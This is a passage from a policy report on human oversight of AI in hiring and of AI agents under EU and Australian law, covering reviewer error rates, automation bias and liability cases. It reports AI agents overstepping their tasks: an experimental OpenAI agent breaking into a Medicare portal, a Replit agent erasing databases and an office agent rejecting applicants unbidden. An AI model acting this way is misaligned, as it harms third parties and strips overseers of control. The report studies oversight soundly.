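| Case | Wrong before review | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| She catches 90% of errors | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| She overrides only 1% of correct outputs | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| She rarely intervenes: catches 20%, overrides 1% | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
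| 10% of outputs are wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 1% of outputs are wrong | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 16.1 |

When most outputs are correct, a reviewer who wrongly overrides even a small share of them can do more harm than one who misses a large share of the errors. Raising her catch rate from 60% to 90% still leaves more wrong results than having no reviewer, but cutting her unjustified overrides to 1% leaves fewer.

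The last two rows are more surprising. The same reviewer helps when 10% of outputs are wrong and does harm when 1% are. Review reduces the number of wrong results only if

*error rate × share caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overturned*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a tool's errors. If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns less than about 1.9% of the correct outputs. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A company that moves to a better model could therefore find that human review adds more errors than it removes, even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

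Some evidence suggests that overrides can lead to worse decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms, in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. This finding is a correlation and predates language models. The review rightly doesn't conclude that less human discretion is always better.

Counting mistakes also treats them as equally serious. If a missed error does three times as much harm as an unjustified override, the original reviewer is worth having, because 5.4 × 3 is more than 14.6. In medicine the ratio could be far higher. The retailer can also make overrides less harmful by having the recruiter's objection send a CV to a second reader instead of reversing the ranking. An unjustified objection then wastes only a few minutes.

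Human oversight works only if the company knows how quickly reviewers have to work and what share of errors they catch. A reviewer who has to check 300 outputs in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks, and assuming that she catches 60% of subtle errors would be optimistic.

### Oversight as an excuse

Requiring a human reviewer may do harm if the organisation doesn't know whether the reviewer catches errors, as Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). People can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule requiring human oversight reassures those worried about the algorithm's risks without removing those risks. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who signs off on each decision, and avoid answering for the harm.

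The experiments mostly support the first step. It is fair to say that people who see a biased ranking can't reliably correct it, but this is too pessimistic as a general rule, because small changes in how people work can improve the results. The second step depends on what else the law requires. Under the AI Act, human oversight will be one of several requirements for a high-risk hiring tool, alongside testing and risk management, so a provider can't offer a recruiter's oversight in place of an accuracy figure. In practice, though, a software firm that finds a bias late in development may still be tempted to write "a recruiter should check for this" in the instructions and release the tool.

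The anthropologist Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but may have had very little control over it.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a *responsibility gap*, in which control and responsibility are so far separated that nobody can properly answer for the outcome. In a crumple zone, by contrast, the wrong person answers for it. The recruiter fits this description quite well. She didn't choose the model, can't see its instructions and has 96 seconds, but her name is on the rejection.

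Both arguments are strongest against oversight that exists only on paper, and weaker against an organisation that measures what its reviewers catch and changes the system when they catch too little.

### Better screens, training and sampling

A better interface can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models judged the recommendation to be. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

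This is good evidence that oversight can be improved, but the interval is too wide to show whether the gain is large or trivial. The warning light was unusually useful here because half of the recommendations were wrong. If only 3% were wrong, even a light that rarely gave a false warning would give many more false warnings than true ones, for the same reason that most of the reviewer's overrides were unjustified. The light would also stay green if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

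Explanations are a less dependable remedy. The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. A recruiter can easily check "ranked low because she has no forklift licence" against a CV, but not "ranked low because of limited leadership potential". Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance. A recruiter who did this for every applicant would lose most of the time the tool saves, but she could do it for a few each day.

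Training has mixed results. The 20-hour course didn't protect doctors from planted errors. Wilson and colleagues found that participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status if they first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how quickly people sort words or pictures. Previous experience of hiring or of AI made no clear difference. Teaching people about one bias may therefore help more than general lessons on AI, though a single experiment isn't enough to establish this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges, in which it was also difficult to give useful help to people who could see the output of an AI that is usually, but not always, correct.

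With sampling, the reviewer could spend 16 minutes on each of 30 randomly chosen outputs each day, instead of 96 seconds on each of 300. After 20 working days she would have examined 600. If 18 of them were wrong, the retailer could estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 4.4%. A jump to 8% would stand out. The retailer could also insert known errors into ordinary work and count how many its recruiters catch, a figure missing from most discussions of oversight.

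A random sample doesn't protect the 270 people whose results nobody read that day, so it is better for catching recurring faults than rare disasters. The retailer could combine it with full review of the cases most likely to matter, such as applicants just below the cut-off. The amount of review needed depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison in which two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, but one needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach a reliability target and the other only 29.6%.

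Mao and colleagues would start earlier, by writing oversight into the software's requirements. They examine what the system does and each person's role, identify where someone has more responsibility than control, and write a requirement to address each gap. For the CV tool, one requirement might be that the recruiter must see the original CV next to the model's summary. In a small test, experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project.

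### Questions for the retailer

The November 2026 study by Punzi and colleagues includes questions on Article 14. The retailer, like the provider, has to answer many of them, because the retailer employs the overseer. The table lists some of these questions, with illustrative answers based on the evidence above.

| Question | A possible answer for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for oversight? | A named recruiter for individual cases, and the head of hiring for the totals |
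| At which stages does a person check? | After the tool reads a CV as well as after it ranks the applicants, since a misread CV spoils everything later |
| What does the overseer see? | The original CV, the model's summary and the reasons for the rank |
| Does more than one person review a case, and what if they disagree? | A second recruiter reads disputed cases without seeing the ranking |
| When should someone override the tool or not use it? | When the reason given contradicts the CV, or the CV is in a language the firm hasn't tested |
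| Can overseers correct things outside a list of set exceptions? | Yes, including parsing errors and individual ranks |
| What happens to overrides? | The system logs them with a reason, and the software firm reviews them each month |

Some of these answers conflict. A recruiter who sees more information needs more time, and one who can override anything will make more unjustified overrides as well as more justified ones. A second reviewer helps less if she has seen the same ranking. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, cites research in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgements less diverse, so two recruiters might easily agree on the same mistake.

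Punzi and colleagues also ask how the system shows recruiters that two candidates' scores are too close to separate. This matters because Wilson and colleagues found that people followed biased advice when the candidates were about equally good. If the tool showed such candidates as tied, the recruiter would have to choose between them herself. She might bring her own biases to the decision, but she would at least know that it was hers.

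Explanations written by the general-purpose model itself may be unreliable. A model can give a sensible reason for a low rank that had little to do with how it arrived at the rank. The software firm can check this the same way it tests for career gaps, by changing the fact the explanation mentions and seeing whether the rank changes, but the recruiter normally can't do so from her screen.

The questions also cover what happens after someone stops the system. If the recruiter finds in June that the tool has been misreading career gaps, switching it off protects future applicants, but the retailer still has to decide whether to reopen the applications it rejected in April and May, and who will read them.

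## Who oversees a model that acts as an agent?

If the retailer stops its CV tool, someone can still reread the applications, because the tool only ranked them. An agent might already have emailed the rejections, filled the interview slots and closed the vacancy.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the use of tools, such as a calendar, an inbox or a web browser, as the critical difference between an agent and a language model alone. The underlying model may be the same in both cases.

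### Ten thousand small actions

Suppose the retailer gives an agent the first round of hiring for a vacancy with 400 applicants. The agent takes 25 actions for each applicant, such as opening a file, looking up a qualification or checking a date. A recruiter who spent ten seconds approving each of the 10,000 actions would need almost 28 hours, slightly more than she would need to read all 400 CVs herself at four minutes each.

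She could look at the totals instead. But if one action in a thousand goes wrong, the agent makes ten mistakes, probably too few to show up in the retailer's hiring figures. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that more diligent reviewers wouldn't solve this. Intervening in single actions removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and aggregate patterns are too coarse to reveal harms that nobody can recognise until afterwards.

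The recruiter also can't undo everything an agent does. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, an overseer should be able to reverse an output. The recruiter can easily reverse a candidate's position on a list, but she can't unsend a rejection. Agents have unexpectedly done worse damage in software development. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

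The retailer could require approval only for irreversible steps, which would cut 10,000 approvals to a few hundred. This seems the most sensible first measure, though the recruiter would again be confirming hundreds of rejections in an afternoon. It also depends on knowing which steps are irreversible, and even reading a confidential file is one of them.

Sometimes harm comes from a series of decisions more than from any one of them. *Regulating AI Agents* opens with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and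 gave away a PlayStation. The stakes were trivial, but it is awkward for deployers that good results in one office were such a poor guide to results in the next, even with another AI supervising.

### Fourteen applicants and nine interview slots

An agent can also take on a purpose during a task. Schnurr's cases about chat systems have an agent version, in which a general assistant is given tools and the ability to plan, then does something high-risk that nobody deployed it to do.

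For example, the retailer buys a general office agent and connects it to the company's inbox and calendar. A manager asks it to arrange Thursday's interviews, but there are 14 applicants for nine slots. The agent opens the CVs, picks nine people and politely rejects the other five by email.

Filtering job applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act. But the manager asked for scheduling, the retailer bought the agent for administration, and its maker never mentioned hiring. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changed the agent's purpose would become its new provider, but it is hard to say who that was, or whether anyone intended the change. By contrast, a recruiter who types "compare these candidates" into a chat assistant has at least asked for the comparison.

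The retailer bears some blame, because somebody had to choose among 14 people for nine slots and the retailer had given the agent access to their applications. But "intended purpose" poorly describes a step the manager never thought about.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent's legal duties depend much more on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights they affect than on its internal design. The provider's basic task is therefore to inventory all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The paper's table puts ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails in a single recruitment category marked high-risk.

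This is good advice for a software firm that sells a recruitment agent, because the firm chooses the tools and knows what they are for. It works less well for a general agent. Customers connect their own inboxes and databases, so the maker's inventory may list only "reads and sends email". Even a complete list of tools would not show what customers use them for, since the same email tool can send a lunch invitation or a job rejection.

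The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, classifying general agents as high-risk could legally bar some of them from the EU market once the rules apply in December 2027.

*Regulating AI Agents* expresses more doubt that the Act's categories fit agents at all. Most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act also assumes that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. None of these assumptions fits the interview agent well. The paper finds that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between developers, system providers and deployers, and that regulators who check only occasionally lack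 the tools to intervene. It concludes that policymakers need to change their approach.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one advises companies that must comply with current law and the other addresses the people who could change it. The retailer still cannot determine from either approach who the provider was on Thursday.

A third answer is that the agent's maker was the provider of a high-risk system all along. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a maker that advertised the agent for "any office task" without excluding hiring would have had a provider's duties before the manager gave the agent any instructions.

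This has the advantage of giving the duty to a company that can address the problem, since the maker can design the agent to stop before it selects people. But the maker can avoid the duty by excluding hiring in all its materials. With a chat assistant, an exclusion at least tells customers what not to ask for. The manager in the example never asked for a selection, so even if she had followed the maker's terms exactly, the agent could still have rejected the five applicants, and there would have been no provider.

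It would be reasonable to expect a maker that excludes hiring to also build that exclusion into the agent, so that the agent hands the task back when scheduling applicants turns into selecting them. The limit wouldn't work every time, but the maker could test it, for instance by running 500 scheduling tasks with more applicants than slots and counting how often the agent stops.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents as of early 2026, and its help desk described its own views on them as preliminary.

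### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than almost anyone else. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve used agents for work every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

Participants put most of their oversight effort in before and after the agent ran. Some spent a long time on settings and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others accepted the defaults. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke the work into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

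Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Stepping in was also frustrating. One participant found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so stopping it, rewriting the request and starting again was easier.

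Participants talked most about reviewing work after it was finished, and they reviewed more strictly when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was tiring partly because developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else.

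To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

These shortcuts are understandable, and the researchers regard them more as necessary adaptations than as laziness. The second can work well if a person has carefully checked the tests, but if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding could make both wrong. The last is the most worrying because it removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One participant reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it, though they hadn't known the programming language a month earlier.

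The study relies on what participants said about their own work, so it can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers and sells coding agents. The tasks were also small, which the researchers think may explain why nobody felt much need to watch the agents. With longer tasks, live monitoring might become more valuable, or people might give up on it.

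Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to struggle more, and the retailer's manager would have further disadvantages. A developer can usually rerun the code or go back to an earlier version. The manager has no test that fails when the agent picks the wrong nine people, and may see only a calendar that looks in order.

### Setting limits and answering for them

Baum and colleagues propose a theory of *anticipatory oversight* that resembles the developers' habit. The overseer does much of her work before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. After the agent acts, she inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda for next time.

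Their example is an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It handles dozens of messages an hour, some of them confidential, from students, collaborators and journalists. In her agenda, she might forbid it to share unpublished results and tell it to pass anything from a journalist to her. The handover conditions bring her in while the agent is working, so the proposal supplements ordinary monitoring.

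Managers have long delegated like this, setting goals beforehand and judging results later. But a human assistant picks up much that nobody writes down, and a manager can ask her whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think an overseer can't rely on either with an AI agent, so the overseer has to explain the wider reasons behind a task.

They explain this with the philosophical notion of tracking. A system *tracks* a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. A self-driving car might track the immediate reasons, braking for every pedestrian, but not its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The interview agent tracked the instruction to fill nine slots, but not any commitment the retailer had made that people decide who gets an interview.

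The overseer must also answer for what happens. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, and it holds even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Being answerable means that she must explain which limits she set and why, not that she is guilty.

This is better than giving someone a screen full of actions and blaming her for the one she missed, because here the person responsible has some power to shape what the agent does. Whether it suits a deployer who can't predict what the model will do depends on the kind of limit.

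Limits on access suit such a deployer well. If the agent cannot email applicants, the retailer doesn't need to guess whether it would. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly says that, for security, providers should restrict an agent's privileges through controls outside the model. The retailer gives up some convenience, but the limit holds even if the developer replaces the model.

Limits stated in words are much less dependable. The effect of "Treat applicants fairly" depends on how the model interprets it, which the retailer can't determine by inspecting the weights. Handover conditions have the same weakness when the agent has to detect when they are met. "Ask me before any hiring decision" would have protected the five applicants only if the model had classified picking nine people as a hiring decision, and it might well have classified it as scheduling. The retailer could first test the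 instruction on a few dozen old cases, but an update to the model could change the result.

It therefore seems fair to hold the retailer responsible for the access it gave the agent and for whether anyone read the logs. Holding the retailer solely responsible is harder to justify when the agent disregards a clear instruction, because the developer was better able to prevent that. Baum and colleagues allow for such a division by distinguishing failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and assigning responsibility for each differently. In the hiring example, specification and inspection would mostly fall to the retailer. Translation, which presumably means turning the retailer's wishes into a form the agent can use, would fall largely to the agent's maker, and compliance largely to the model's developer.

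The paper also discusses the objection that setting an agenda could give people an illusion of control. This seems a serious danger for a small employer that ticks boxes on a settings page. Someone who has written a careful list of rules may feel less need to check whether the agent follows them.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In the hiring example, several companies each hold part of the knowledge and power. OpenAI held nearly all of both when one of its agents overstepped its task in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September.

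Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to the portal and retrieved internal files to look for it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Its review also identified activity affecting three other Australian public bodies.

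Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct most of what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying the *Guardian*'s reporting, adds the contact with the signals agency and the first request to OpenAI for details. Dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls a day later than in American accounts.

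| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
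| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | The national signals agency |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | |

It is hard to name anyone who was overseeing this run. OpenAI developed the model and was the agent's only deployer, so no other company was in a position to watch. If any run-time check covered the task, it didn't lead anyone to act. OpenAI's security team found the breach by reviewing billions of earlier runs after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. Institutional oversight therefore worked, but up to 54 days late.

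OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government took another nine days to pass the message to the prime minister's office. The government was partly to blame for that delay, but OpenAI had sent its report to a public inbox and could surely have found a better address.

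The first notice was also wrong about credentials. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's statement in late September listed them among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia could not check this against the records of the model's actions, because OpenAI held them.

OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when OpenAI conceded that it had botched its response.

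A fixed deadline would probably have helped. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have required OpenAI to report by about 17 August. However, the Code probably would not apply to an experimental model that nobody outside the company could use, and the report would have gone to the AI Office, which would not have helped an agency in Canberra.

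That agency was outside the value chain. It hadn't bought or deployed the agent, so it had no instructions to follow and no supplier to complain to. The rejected applicant at least knows which retailer turned her down. An agent can affect any organisation whose website it visits.

The limit OpenAI had set in advance was its expectation that the model would use published statistics, but the model had enough access to go further. According to Gibson, the company has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Most of these measures limit what the model can access, which doesn't require predicting what it will do. A retailer needs such limits at least as much as the company that trained the model.

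Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government hasn't published the review's findings, so outsiders can't yet compare them with OpenAI's account.

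Another suggestion is a criminal offence of failure to prevent, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence is similar to anticipatory oversight but narrower, because a company that had taken reasonable steps would not commit it, whereas Baum and colleagues would still expect that company to answer for the result.

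The planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies, those with the most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). They fit the Medicare case, where the developer ran the agent itself. If a retailer's office agent did the same thing to the same portal, the retailer might be the first to see it in the logs, but the plans announced so far don't clearly require the retailer to tell anyone.

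## Who is liable when oversight fails?

Australia's proposed offence would punish a company that failed to prevent harm, while civil liability makes a company compensate the people it harmed. Civil liability rarely requires anyone to test a model or employ an overseer, but a company that expects to pay for bad results has a reason to do both.

### Fault and strict liability

Under *fault liability*, an injured person usually has to prove that the defendant was careless, that she suffered a loss and that the carelessness caused it. Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it was careful, but the injured person still has to prove the defect.

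Fault liability can lead to oversight, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose it would cost the software firm €30,000 a year to test whether its CV tool marks down people with career gaps. Testing would cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 2% a year, and a fault would cost applicants €500,000 in total.

*Expected harm avoided = (0.10 − 0.02) × €500,000 = €40,000*

The tests prevent more harm than they cost, so a court could reasonably call it careless to skip them. American lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in 1947. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, testing would also save it money. But if only a quarter of the harmed applicants claimed, the tests would cut its expected payments by only €10,000, and skipping them would be cheaper.

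Fault also depends on what a company could have foreseen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't favour those who deploy unpredictable agents. Courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. The argument seems right for an employer that gives an agent access to its inbox in December 2026, but less convincing for a subtle bias in how a model summarises CVs, which an employer might never think to look for.

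Blaming the software doesn't remove liability either. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces those rules for products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Member states must write the directive into national law by that date.

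The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Providers of AI systems therefore count as manufacturers, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

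The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. In an AI product, that could be the model's developer. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. But the component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. A developer would presumably argue that its model worked as documented and that the software firm used it badly. It is hard to predict how a court would decide, because there is no obvious standard for judging the safety of a model with no particular task.

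Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act can similarly turn a deployer into a provider, although a company could meet one test and not the other. The modifier isn't liable for defects in parts of the product that the modification didn't affect.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect was caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else, so it has a strong reason to keep testing after sale. The change also covers a gap in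 the AI Act's rules on updates, because liability doesn't depend on whether the update was a substantial modification.

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely.

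These presumptions connect liability to oversight. For example, if a medical device lacked a legally required way to override its output, an injured patient might not have to prove anything else about the software to establish a defect.

If the 82-year-old hospital patient whose alarm didn't go off came to harm, she would have a fairly good claim against the vendor of System C, whose alarm settings were wrong for her. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with C, and A's risk ratings were an expected input. The vendor of A could argue that its update made the ratings more accurate, so A wasn't defective. The hospital didn't make either system, so she would normally have to prove that it was careless, for example that it ignored a notice of the update.

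### Harms the directive leaves out

Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation under the directive for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work aren't covered. Under the recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive, though other laws may.

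ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, concludes that a company that sells an agent under its own name will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The interview agent that rejected five applicants caused neither kind of harm the directive covers, since it injured nobody and damaged no property.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. When it announced the proposal, the Commission said compensation would become easier to get in cases such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment.

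The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped claimants prove their case, but it wouldn't have made anyone liable who wasn't already liable under national law. Without it, a rejected applicant depends on her own country's rules to obtain a ranking, a log or a test result, and those rules vary.

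The debate has resumed since the summer's incidents with agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, spoke with Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal and argued for new rules. The Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

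### Mobley v. Workday

In the American case closest to the CV tool, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at these companies and got none of them. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

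Workday replied that it only sells software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that an outside company can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

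Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know this. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor can't be liable, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. This seems a strong argument for extending liability beyond the employer, and it would also apply to a software firm that hid a known bias from the retailer.

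The order relied on the allegation that Workday's tools recommend and reject candidates rather than just applying the employer's criteria. A tool that follows an employer's instruction to remove everyone without a forklift licence would be easier to defend.

The case has grown since then, but the court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, a step with a "low bar" according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A June 2026 ruling allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

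More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- Each employer switches on and configures the features, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
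- The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.
- Applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that didn't.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because the results in question are rejection or silence, which most applicants get from any employer, so they reveal little about bias. The missing ages are a more serious problem. An employer may leave dates of birth out of a screening tool to prevent discrimination, but without them nobody can easily use the tool's records to check whether it discriminated anyway.

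Workday's argument about recruiters makes human oversight part of the legal dispute. The claim that employers delegated decisions to Workday is harder to support if recruiters really make those decisions, and more plausible if recruiters mostly accept what the software recommends. Since Wilson and colleagues found that people often follow biased recommendations, a court shouldn't settle this by asking who entered the final decision.

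The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford to. The defendant is the software vendor, so even a complete victory for Mobley wouldn't decide whether the developer of a general-purpose model used in a hiring tool is liable.

Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, was filed in California in January 2026. It alleges, under consumer-reporting law, that Eightfold's tools profile and score applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The case could help applicants with proof, because an applicant who could see her score would at least know what to challenge.

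### Suits against model developers

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the Character.AI chatbot app, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed her product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. The judge also let her pursue Google, a model supplier, as the maker of a component, partly because she alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

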